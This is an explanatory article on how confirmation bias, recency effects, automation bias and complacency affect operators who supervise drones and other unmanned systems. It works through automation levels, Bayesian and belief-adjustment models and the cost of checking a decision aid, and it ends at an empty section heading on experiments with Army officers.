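# Confirmation bias, recency effects and automation bias in the supervision of unmanned systems

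## What supervisors of unmanned systems do, and the biases at issue

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no one aboard, such as a drone, cruise missile or robot submarine, that people direct from elsewhere. As onboard computers improve, these people steer less and spend more of their time watching displays, checking plans and deciding whether to accept what software recommends. Three systematic errors can affect these judgments. Confirmation bias is favouring evidence for what one already believes. The recency effect is giving too much weight to the latest information. Automation bias is relying on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence.

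### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer runs the vehicle or process. The operator sees the task only through displays that the computer produces from its sensor data, so even evidence of a computer error usually reaches the operator through a computer. The operator also acts on the task only through controls whose inputs the computer turns into movement.

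In the simulator that Cummings and Mitchell describe in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, one person watches four drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), fly a prearranged mission and replans when something unexpected happens. Suppose an operator with a similar set-up has Drone 3 watching a bridge that a friendly convoy will cross in forty minutes. A sensor picks up a long vehicle beside a farm twenty kilometres to the north. The computer labels it a probable mobile missile launcher and proposes sending Drone 3 to look. Accepting would leave the bridge unwatched, but if the operator refuses and the label is right, the launcher may be gone before another drone is free.

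Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan a list of five tasks that make up the supervisor's job. They usually come in this order:

1. Plan: before take-off, the operator decides which drone will watch which place.
2. Instruct: the operator enters routes and timings into the computer.
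3. Monitor: the operator checks that the drones are doing what the plan requires.
4. Intervene: the operator corrects a route or changes an assignment.
5. Learn: afterwards, the operator uses what happened to plan the next mission better.

The cycle can repeat many times within one mission. Complex missions need more planning and instruction, and the quality of that early work affects how much the operator must monitor and intervene later. The proposal to move Drone 3 arrives in the middle of the cycle, while the operator must still watch three other aircraft.

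Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying. The next handles navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid, and the one around that manages the mission and payload (sensors or weapons). A further loop monitors the health of the whole system. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. A person flying one drone by hand therefore has little attention left for its mission, and even less for other drones. One person can control several drones only once a computer has fully taken over the innermost loop, which leaves the person with mostly judgment tasks.

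Armed forces are moving toward this kind of supervision to get more out of each operator. Chen and colleagues expected future battlefields to hold hundreds of unmanned vehicles, and thought it desirable for one person to supervise several, even though that adds to an already heavy workload. The same change may reach crewed aircraft. In a conference paper on fighter pilots with escort drones, Ernst and colleagues expect planning and managing the drones' tasks to become one of the pilot's main jobs, while traditional piloting duties shrink.

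### How much the computer decides

The usual scale for describing how a person and a machine divide a decision has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). That work reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, at different degrees of automation. The table paraphrases Chen and colleagues' version of the scale and adds what each level would mean for Drone 3.

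| Level | What the computer does | The move of Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator alone works out whether to send a drone, and which |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every possible reassignment |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two drones with enough fuel |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends Drone 3, and the operator enters the new route |
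| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Drone 3 turns north when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Drone 3 turns north after thirty seconds unless the operator presses "reject" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary | Drone 3 turns north and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The operator finds out by asking for Drone 3's status |
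| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program so determines | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | Drone 3 turns north whatever the operator wants |

Cummings and Mitchell place management by consent at level 5, where the computer acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception at level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. Some weapons offer both. Cummings and colleagues describe the Patriot air-defence missile as having a semi-automatic mode that works by consent and an automatic mode that works by exception.

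Management by consent and management by exception formally differ by one step, but they treat an operator's silence in opposite ways. If the operator is busy with Drone 1 when the proposal appears, management by consent leaves Drone 3 at the bridge, and nobody looks at the launcher. Under management by exception, Drone 3 leaves and the convoy goes unwatched. The outcomes differ in the same way when an operator has doubts but cannot settle them within the half-minute.

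A single number can also fail to show which part of a task the computer influences. Cummings and colleagues cite a proposal by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others to split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and give each its own level. The retasking proposal may sit at level 5 for the decision, since the operator has to approve it. But the software has already labelled a blurred shape a "probable launcher" at the analysis stage, and the operator who presses "accept" may never have questioned that label. In remarks published by the National Academies, Cummings warned against fixating on the specific numbers.

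No level of automation eliminates the problem of judgment. Cummings and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in aviation, list the problems caused by too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose skills and track of the situation, and the software may fail in circumstances its designers did not foresee. With too little, operators have more to keep in mind under time pressure, and their decisions are subject to human biases and heuristics. Moving a decision from a person to a computer may remove some errors of unaided judgment, but operators may then rely on the computer when they should not.

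### Heuristics, and the errors that come with them

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses part of the available information to reach a quick judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use a few of these shortcuts to turn hard questions about probability into easier ones. They compared this to judging distance by sharpness. Nearer objects usually do look sharper, so the rule has some validity, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. The paper's abstract describes the shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective" but also as a source of systematic and predictable errors. A bias, in this sense, is an error that leans in a consistent direction. It comes from using a shortcut in the wrong conditions, so the use of a shortcut does not by itself show that someone judged badly.

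Our operator sees a long vehicle under a tarpaulin, half hidden by trees, and thinks "launcher" because it looks like one. Tversky and Kahneman call this heuristic representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. The resemblance is some evidence, but judging by it alone ignores how many long vehicles stand on farms in the region and how few of them are launchers.

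Availability is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If the operator spent last week studying footage of launchers on farms, a launcher will seem more likely today, whether or not there are any in this valley.

Anchoring means starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. For example, a computer might estimate an 80 per cent chance that a launcher is present. The operator then learns that the sensor was looking through heavy haze, which should lower the estimate a lot, but lowers it only to 70. Tversky and Kahneman tied anchoring mainly to numerical estimates. Cummings and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any first guess or hypothesis that a person fails to revise properly when new information comes in. This broader usage is common in writing about military decisions, and it makes anchoring hard to distinguish from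 the primacy effect and confirmation bias.

The primacy effect is the tendency to give the earliest information more weight than it deserves, and the recency effect is the tendency to give too much weight to the latest. For example, a patrol reports soldiers near the farm, then an analyst reports ordinary farm machinery in the yard, and then a villager telephones to say that the vehicle is a drilling rig. An operator who decides on "launcher" because the patrol's message came first shows primacy, while one who decides on "drilling rig" because the call came last shows recency. Each would have reached the other's conclusion if the same messages had arrived in reverse order, and this dependence on order identifies the two effects.

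New information often deserves extra weight. An operator tracking a moving vehicle is right to prefer a position reported two minutes ago to one reported an hour ago. The recency effect occurs when an operator gives newer evidence more weight than its newness justifies. Availability can also involve recent events, but it draws on memories of other cases, such as last week's footage, while the recency effect concerns the order of evidence within the current case.

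In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes, expects or is inclined to suppose. He contrasts it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. People with confirmation bias do much the same without intending to or noticing, and they can do it even when they have no personal stake in the answer. The bias does not depend on the order of evidence in the way that recency effects do.

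If the operator came on shift believing that the enemy hides launchers on farms, the bias could enter at several points. The operator may request a close view of the raised tube on the vehicle but not of the yard around it, may take three men standing nearby for a launch crew, and may dismiss the villager's call as unreliable despite having acted on a similar call the day before. Cummings and colleagues use a separate term, assimilation bias, for distorting contradictory information to fit an existing belief. This falls within Nickerson's definition because it is a biased form of interpretation.

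The raised tube illustrates another of Nickerson's points: an observation is weak evidence about a hypothesis unless it is clearly more or less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A launcher has a raised tube, but a drilling rig also appears to have one from a distance. An operator who checks only whether the image fits a launcher will grow more confident on evidence that barely distinguishes between the two.

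In practice these errors overlap. The reference entry *confirmation bias*, following Nickerson, connects the bias to primacy and anchoring, since the first information a person meets can supply the belief that they then protect. To separate these errors, a researcher has to control where the belief came from. If reversing the order of the messages reverses the operator's verdict, the order caused it. If the operator says "launcher" in both orders, a belief held before the first message is a more likely cause.

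### Automation bias and complacency

In automation bias, the belief comes from the machine. Cummings and colleagues define it as accepting a computer-generated solution as correct and disregarding contradictory information or not looking for it. More recent writing on artificial intelligence often uses a broader definition. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That definition suits policy, but it covers almost every kind of excessive trust. The narrower definition is easier to test because it specifies what the operator failed to do with the other evidence.

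Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, the operator sends Drone 3 north on the computer's advice when an image from the previous day, one click away, shows a drilling rig in the same spot. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, while the operator is thinking about the farm, Drone 2 starts to lose fuel too fast and the warning fails to sound. The fuel gauge on the screen plainly shows the loss, but the operator does not notice.

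In both cases, evidence that would have corrected the error was available to the operator. If nobody had photographed the farm before and the operator had no other source, accepting the proposal would still have been a mistake, but the software would have been at fault. Whether the operator could easily find the evidence matters when someone reconstructs an error, because evidence that stands out in hindsight may have been three menus deep at the time.

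Automation bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other, as when an operator accepts the computer's label "launcher" and then looks only for signs that support it. They can also conflict. An operator convinced that the farm is harmless may dismiss a correct alert, which then looks like algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. The same operator might trust the computer too much and, an hour later, too little.

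Complacency differs from automation bias, though writers often use the two terms loosely. It means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so it concerns where an operator's attention goes rather than how much the computer's output counts in a judgment. If the fuel system is fallible enough to need a look every five minutes, an operator who has not looked for twenty is complacent even if the fuel is fine. Complacency can lead to an omission error, and probably would in the case of Drone 2. But an operator can also make a commission error without neglecting to check, by opening the old image, studying the drilling rig, and still accepting the computer's output on the assumption that it must be based on more information. Rare checks of a very reliable system may be a sensible use of time when little is at stake.

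Researchers disagree about where complacency belongs on the ten-level scale. Chen and colleagues associate it with level 10, where a person has nothing to do but watch. Cummings and colleagues list it, with boredom, among the results of too little automation. Both may be right about particular jobs, but researchers who report complacency have to show what the operators failed to check and how often they should have checked it.

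### Where the question comes from

Much of this vocabulary entered the study of unmanned systems through network centric warfare, a plan to gain combat power by linking forces so that they share information. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan (2004), in a report for Boeing's Phantom Works, named eight problems that such networks would create for the people supervising them. Their later chapter lists ten: information overload, appropriate levels of automation, adaptive automation (automation whose level changes with circumstances), distributed decision-making and team coordination, complexity, decision biases, attention allocation, supervisory monitoring of operators, trust and reliability, and accountability. They did not rank the ten and expected them to overlap.

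Decision biases appear on both lists because networks speed up the flow of information, so people have to decide quickly with imperfect knowledge. Cummings and colleagues argue that people under this pressure rely on experience, intuition and heuristics rather than the calculations of rational decision theory. Heuristics can introduce bias when people have a lot of information and little time.

In the same passage, however, they grant that people can be effective when they use experience to solve ill-structured problems under stress, meaning problems with no clear procedure or single right answer. This view is associated with naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings. In the same sentence, they warn that people are prone to fallible heuristics and to biases "heavily influenced by experience", so they treat experience as a source of both good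 judgment and bias.

An operator with ten years' practice might respond to the proposal to move Drone 3 by glancing at the map, looking at the image for four seconds and pressing "accept". That may be expertise, the quick recognition of a pattern that a novice would need minutes to work out. It may equally be automation bias, or a belief about farms and launchers that nobody has tested for years. Someone watching from across the room could not tell which of the three it was. The evidence has to establish when such shortcuts serve an experienced supervisor well, when they mislead, and whether anyone can tell which is happening before the drone has left the bridge.

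## Theory: how evidence and machine advice are weighed

An operator's judgment can be called biased only in comparison with a standard of sound judgment. For order effects, researchers usually use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Reliance on a machine needs a further standard, because an operator watching four aircraft cannot check everything, and following a fallible computer is often the best choice available.

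### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. An operator who thinks the vehicle on the farm is as likely to be a launcher as not has odds of 1 to 1. One who is 80 per cent sure has odds of 4 to 1. When evidence arrives, the operator should multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the probability of getting it if the vehicle is something else. Suppose patrols report soldiers near 80 per cent of launchers but near only 20 per cent of harmless farm vehicles. A report of soldiers then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and it raises an operator's odds that the vehicle is a launcher from even to 4 to 1. A villager's call that is four times as likely when the vehicle is harmless has a ratio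 of 1/4, and it brings the odds back to even.

The starting odds also matter. If only one in twenty long vehicles on farms in the region is a launcher, the operator should start at odds of 1 to 19, and the patrol's report raises the probability only to about 17 per cent. An operator who judges by resemblance, the shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman described, ignores those odds. From a distance, a drilling rig also seems to have a raised tube, so the tube has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

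Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same answer in any order, so it produces no primacy or recency effects. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls this property informational path independence, meaning that a person's final belief depends on the information they have, not on the order in which it arrived. Two operators who start from the same odds and receive the same messages in opposite orders should therefore reach the same belief.

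Some apparent order effects are not errors, however, because newer reports deserve extra weight when the situation may have changed. People seem to be sensitive to this. *Learning Myopia*, a paper on how people learn categories, recounts older findings that recency effects changed when experimenters made successive outcomes depend on one another. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that, in a Bayesian model, the order of questions can also affect a person's answers if the person believes the questions are correlated. For example, an operator who associates launchers with hostile areas may answer "is this a launcher?" differently after first answering "is this area hostile?"

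Primacy can also arise when a person applies Bayes' rule but is unsure of the starting odds. An operator new to the valley may not know whether launchers make up 1 per cent of long vehicles or 30 per cent, and so may consider a range of starting odds. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* studies people who respond to a message by keeping only some of their possible starting odds and applying Bayes' rule to those. The choice they make after the first message carries over to the second, which gives the early message a lasting advantage. Only an operator who keeps and updates the full range is sure to avoid this.

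### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people actually combine a series of messages comes from Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their model a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

Belief runs from 0 to 1, and evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief. It equals that belief for negative evidence and one minus that belief for positive evidence. Negative evidence therefore moves a confident person more than equally strong positive evidence does. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects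 on Expert Judgment*, state that the same disconfirming item has a greater impact when the anchor, or current belief, is larger. This is the part of the theory that matters most for experienced operators.

Suppose the operator's belief starts at 0.5, and the patrol's report counts as +0.6 and the villager's call as −0.6. If the report comes first, its weight is 0.5 and belief rises by 0.3 to 0.8. The call then has a weight of 0.8, so belief falls by 0.48 to 0.32. If the call comes first, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises by 0.48 to 0.68.

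| Rule and order | Start | After one message | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, report then call | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Belief adjustment, call then report | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Bayes (ratios 4 and 1/4), report then call | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bayes (ratios 1/4 and 4), call then report | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the two rules agree after one message, so an experiment that stopped there would not detect any error by the operator. They give different results after the second message, because returning from 0.8 to 0.5 requires a fall of 0.3, but the contrast effect produces a fall of 0.48. Two operators who receive the same messages in opposite orders therefore disagree about whether the vehicle is probably a launcher, and each leans towards the last message.

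In this simple version of the model, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the strength of the positive item times the strength of the negative one, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Two conflicting items of strength 0.1 would leave a gap of only 0.01. Recency effects should therefore be largest when strong items conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern. Recency effects were larger when the conflicting items lay further apart in value, and they persisted after training.

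When all the evidence supports the same conclusion, the model predicts no order effect. Items of +0.6 and +0.2 raise an operator's belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt.

The full model has more parts. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky choices, lists the main ones: how people encode evidence, whether they revise step by step or only at the end, how sensitive they are to evidence, and how long and complex the series is. These determine whether the model predicts recency or primacy:

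- **Recency** should appear when evidence conflicts, the series is short and people revise their belief after each item. It should also appear when they give only one judgment at the end but the items are complex, because complex items lead people to work through them one at a time.
- **Primacy** should appear when a short series consists of simple items and people judge only at the end. They then anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the others together. Long series also push towards primacy, because people become less sensitive to evidence as it accumulates.

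If the model is right, the design of a display can affect whether an operator's error is one of primacy or recency. Software that asks for a confidence rating after every message would encourage recency. Showing the same messages in a short list and asking one question at the end might encourage primacy. Late in a long watch, an operator might hardly react to new reports.

When people encode evidence, they may compare it with what they expected rather than with zero. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a version of the model in which each person has a minimum acceptable strength for an argument, and a favourable item that falls short of it lowers belief. An operator who waits ten minutes for a close-up of the farm and gets a faintly launcher-like blur may end up less convinced than before that a launcher is there. Under Bayes' rule, a faint resemblance still supports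 the presence of a launcher, unless a real launcher would have produced a clearer picture, in which case the blur is evidence against one.

Recency may also have a simpler explanation. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who underweight their existing belief each time they update it. In the farm example, an operator who gives the old belief half its proper weight takes the square root of the old odds before multiplying. This operator ends at 33 per cent if the report comes before the call and at 67 per cent if the call comes first, almost the same as in the belief-adjustment model. Giving the wrong weight to the new evidence instead would make the operator react too much or too little, but would not make order matter.

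Messages that agree can distinguish these two explanations much better than conflicting messages can. Suppose a patrol's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and an analyst's has a ratio of 2. An operator who neglects old beliefs ends at 80 per cent if the stronger report comes first and 85 per cent if it comes last. Under the belief-adjustment model, the order of agreeing messages makes no difference. A recency effect among agreeing messages would therefore support the neglect explanation.

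Both accounts describe a typical person, but there may not be one. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of what people believe about an AI's correctness, draws on a model by Henckel and colleagues that separates whether a stated belief changes from how far it changes. Suppose a report should raise ten operators' confidence in a claim from 50 to 80 per cent. Five ignore it and stay at 50, while five move to 80. The average is 65, which looks like general caution, although no operator made a cautious update. Training everyone to react more strongly would not help the five who ignored the report and would make the other five overreact.

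### Confirmation bias in search, interpretation and weighting

Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias covers several errors, which Bayes' rule helps to separate. An operator can err in choosing what evidence to look for, interpreting an observation, or deciding how much weight to give it.

Biased search means looking where support for a belief is likely to turn up. An operator who asks only for close views of the raised tube may judge each picture correctly and still learn almost nothing. Selective search need not produce a false belief if the operator allows for it. It becomes a problem when the operator treats ten uninformative pictures as ten pieces of support, or stops looking as soon as one picture fits the belief.

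In biased interpretation, a belief changes how the operator sees the evidence. An operator who thinks a vehicle is probably a launcher may see three men near it as a launch crew. Using context to read a blurred image is reasonable and often necessary. The error is in then becoming surer that the vehicle is a launcher because it has a crew, which uses the same belief twice.

In biased weighting, the operator recognizes an item as contrary evidence but gives it too little weight. An operator can sensibly discount the villager's call if villagers are often wrong about vehicles, but the discounting is biased if the operator would have believed the same villager saying the opposite.

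Of these errors, biased search has the strongest defence. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, a habit of testing cases in which one expects to find the property of interest. They use a puzzle in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2", tried sets such as 6, 8, 10, and grew more confident each time they heard "yes". But the rule was any increasing numbers, so no set that went up by 2 could have revealed the mistake.

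Wason designed the puzzle to have this effect. Klayman and Ha distinguish positive tests, which try cases that fit the guess, from negative tests, which try cases that do not. They show that the value of a test depends on how the guess relates to the truth.

| True rule | Guess: "increasing by 2" | Can a positive test disprove it? | Can a negative test disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
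| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | No |

If the true rule is narrower than the guess, someone who runs only negative tests will never find the mistake. The advice to look for cases that do not fit one's theory can therefore fail just as badly as the habit it is meant to correct. Looking for such cases is different from looking for evidence that could prove the theory wrong, which a positive test can provide in two of the three rows.

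Positive tests have a further advantage when people are looking for something rare. Suppose a district has 1,000 long vehicles, 20 of them launchers, and an operator believes that the vehicles under tarpaulins are the launchers. In fact, 20 vehicles are covered, but only 10 of those are launchers, and the other 10 launchers stand in the open. Inspecting a covered vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of disproving this belief. Inspecting an uncovered one has a chance of about 1 per cent, because only 10 of the 980 uncovered vehicles are launchers. With few drones and little time, the operator should look under tarpaulins first.

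Klayman and Ha describe the strategy as a default, not as one that always works. People fall back on it when they lack specific information about the task or when its mental demands are high, as they are in a busy control station. People test more widely when they have enough chances to test and no pressure to answer quickly. The wording of the problem also matters. In an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, people did much better at Wason's puzzle when every set of numbers belonged to one of two named classes, "DAX" and "MED", instead of fitting or failing a single rule. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they ran positive tests on both classes. An operator who asks "what would I expect to see if this were a drilling rig?" is also running a positive test on an alternative, which may be easier than trying to disprove "launcher".

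None of this justifies biased interpretation or weighting of evidence. An operator who inspects a covered vehicle, finds a drilling rig and explains it away as a decoy has chosen a good test but discarded its result.

Biased weighting can also make the order of evidence matter. Suppose the operator halves the force of any evidence that contradicts the current view. If the patrol reports first, the villager's call counts as 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the operator ends at 67 per cent. If the call comes first, the patrol's report counts as 2 instead of 4, and the operator ends at 33 per cent. This is primacy, and the final figures are the reverse of those in the recency example above. Many writers link confirmation bias with primacy for this reason.

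Confirmation bias does not necessarily produce primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) models a person with confirmation bias who encounters two opinions in turn, and finds that the person ends up closer to the later one. Primacy appears only in what the paper calls the boomerang regime, where an attempt to persuade pushes the person the other way. The result depends on how the model represents the bias, but it shows that finding recency in an experiment does not rule out confirmation bias.

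### How attention produces complacency and automation bias

A decision aid, meaning software that filters options, recommends one or raises alerts, supplies evidence and also affects whether the operator looks for any more. The most influential theory of this second effect comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention plays the central part in both. Their account runs roughly as follows, with the farm and the fuel warning as examples:

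1. The operator develops what the theory calls complacency potential, a readiness to rely on the automation without checking it. It grows when the system is reliable and consistent, and it varies with the person's attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability.
2. Other tasks compete for attention. With Drone 1 near restricted airspace, the operator spends less time on whatever the computer seems to be handling.
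3. The operator looks less often at the underlying data, such as Drone 2's fuel gauge or yesterday's photograph of the farm. Alternatively, the operator looks at them without taking them in.
4. The operator's understanding of the situation gets worse. While the automation is right, nobody notices.
5. The automation fails, and the operator makes an omission or a commission error.
6. The outcome changes the operator's readiness to rely on the system next time. A failure that the operator notices reduces it, and every uneventful hour increases it.

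The loop in the last step helps explain why experience may offer little protection. Each hour an operator spends with a reliable system adds to the evidence that checking is unnecessary. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both effects appear in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove complacency.

The idea that operators can look at evidence without taking it in is the hardest part of the theory to test. If an operator opens the old photograph, which shows a drilling rig, and still sends Drone 3 north, an observer may find it hard to tell whether the operator missed the rig or noticed it and trusted the computer's advice more. Asking the operator afterwards what the photograph showed would help. An operator who remembers the rig took in the evidence but gave it too little weight, and a display that drew more attention to the photograph would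 probably not fix that.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the Beta-Binomial model as a standard for how far one failure should change a person's trust in an aid. The model treats past performance as a running count of successes and failures. An operator who has seen an aid succeed 18 times in 20 would estimate its reliability at 90 per cent, and one more failure would lower that to about 86 per cent (18 in 21). After 180 successes in 200, one more failure would hardly change the estimate. Dropping to 50 per cent after a single bad recommendation would be an overreaction, and a recency effect that could lead to algorithm aversion. Schreiner and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency in *Time for an update*, where people who saw a series of fictitious study results weighted the latest more heavily than the earlier ones.

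### When following a machine is an error

Suppose a decision aid is right 90 per cent of the time and an operator judging alone is right 80 per cent of the time. There are two possible answers, equally common, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 720 | 180 |
| Aid wrong | 80 | 20 |

The operator and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of them, or about 69 per cent. An operator who knows nothing else should therefore follow the aid whenever they disagree. An operator who does this gets 900 cases right, compared with 800 for one who ignores the aid.

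The policy also produces 80 cases in which the operator gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one. An investigator who looked only at those 80 would see what appeared to be serious automation bias, and would miss the 180 cases in which the same policy corrected a wrong judgment. A count of commission errors is therefore weak evidence of whether people rely on an aid too much, unless it comes with a count of how often they rejected good advice.

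The 69 per cent figure depends on several assumptions, each of which an operator may have good reason to reject. One is how common launchers are. Suppose only one long vehicle in twenty is a launcher, and the aid and the operator are each as accurate on launchers as on harmless vehicles. When the aid says "launcher" and the operator says "harmless", the vehicle is then a launcher only about 11 per cent of the time. The aid is still right in 90 per cent of all cases, but most of its "launcher" labels are false alarms because there are so many more harmless vehicles for it to mislabel.

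Operators are also more accurate on easy images than on hard ones, and the figure of 80 per cent is an average over both. With yesterday's clear photograph of a drilling rig on the screen, the operator might be right 99 per cent of the time. If the two answers are again equally common, the aid is right in only about 8 per cent of disagreements about such images. The operator should override the aid when the evidence in the case makes their own judgment more reliable than the aid's.

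Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the operator and the aid often work from the same blurred picture. Shared mistakes make the aid more trustworthy when the two disagree, but they make agreement less reliable. Suppose the operator gets wrong every case that the aid gets wrong, while the operator's overall accuracy stays at 80 per cent and the aid's at 90. The aid is then right whenever they disagree. When they agree, however, they are wrong in 11 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 3 per cent if their mistakes are independent. An operator who is reassured by the aid's agreement may be treating two readings of the same blurred picture as independent evidence.

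### When checking is worth the cost

Checking takes time, and the operator could spend that time on something else. A check is worthwhile when:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an uncorrected mistake causes a loss of 1,000 and each check a loss of 10, in whatever unit suits the mission, and that a check always finds and corrects a mistake. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an unchecked recommendation carries an expected loss of 50, so the operator should check. If it is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 5, so the operator should accept the recommendation without checking. The break-even point is 99 per cent.

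The more reliable aid will still be wrong about five times in 1,000. An operator who never checks it will miss all five errors, but by this calculation is still right not to check, because the total loss is 5,000, compared with 10,000 for checking every recommendation.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed failure does not show that an operator was complacent, because even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than they should have. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on accident investigation, Moray and Inagaki write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If an operator has to go through three menus to find yesterday's photograph,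 the designer has made checking harder, and an operator who checks less is responding to that difficulty.

The objection also applies to the attention theory. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that operators check automation less when other tasks pile up, but those tasks also make it riskier to look away and check. If looking away from Drone 1 at the wrong moment carries an expected loss of 60, then even the aid that is right 95 per cent of the time is not worth checking just then. The theory predicts less monitoring under heavy workload, but a sensible operator would also monitor less. The theory's definition allows for this, since it describes complacency as monitoring that falls below some standard or optimal level and affects performance, but that level is difficult to specify.

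SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, also notes that the optimum is very hard to define rigorously. It adds that replacing "complacency" with a word such as "self-satisfaction" explains nothing, because neither word identifies a psychological mechanism that would make a controller less vigilant.

*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* tries to calculate the best monitoring strategy in a flight simulation with one automated task by assigning penalties to the way people divide their attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. In that simulation the best strategy was the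 same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the calculation above, where a change in reliability from 95 to 99.5 per cent reversed the answer. How much checking is enough depends on the penalties in a particular task, so a standard worked out for one control station may be wrong for another.

Operators also have to estimate the aid's reliability, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. An aid that is right 98 per cent of the time is below the break-even point, so its recommendations are worth checking, yet it has about a 13 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right. An operator who stops checking after such a run is acting on real but insufficient evidence, and may then never see the failures that would change their mind.

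In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposes dropping the label "complacency" and asking how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. In the calculation, perception is the operator's estimate of how often the aid fails, and tolerance is how heavily they weigh the loss against the trouble of checking. If the loss is a wrongly bombed farm and counts as 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, even the aid that is right 99.5 per cent of the time needs checking every time. An operator who does not check it may have overestimated its reliability, which better information could correct. The operator may also know the failure rate exactly and accept a risk that the commander or the farmer would not.

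## Experiments on the order in which evidence arrives

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts that when strong facts conflict and people revise their judgment after each one, the latest fact will carry too much weight. Leonard Adelman, Terry Bresnick, Martin Tolcott and colleagues tested this prediction in the 1990s on US Army air defence officers, whose job resembles a drone supervisor's. The officers watch aircraft as symbols on a radar display, judge whether each is friendly or hostile, and decide whether to fire, with a computer supplying most of the information.

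### Army officers on paper and in the simulator

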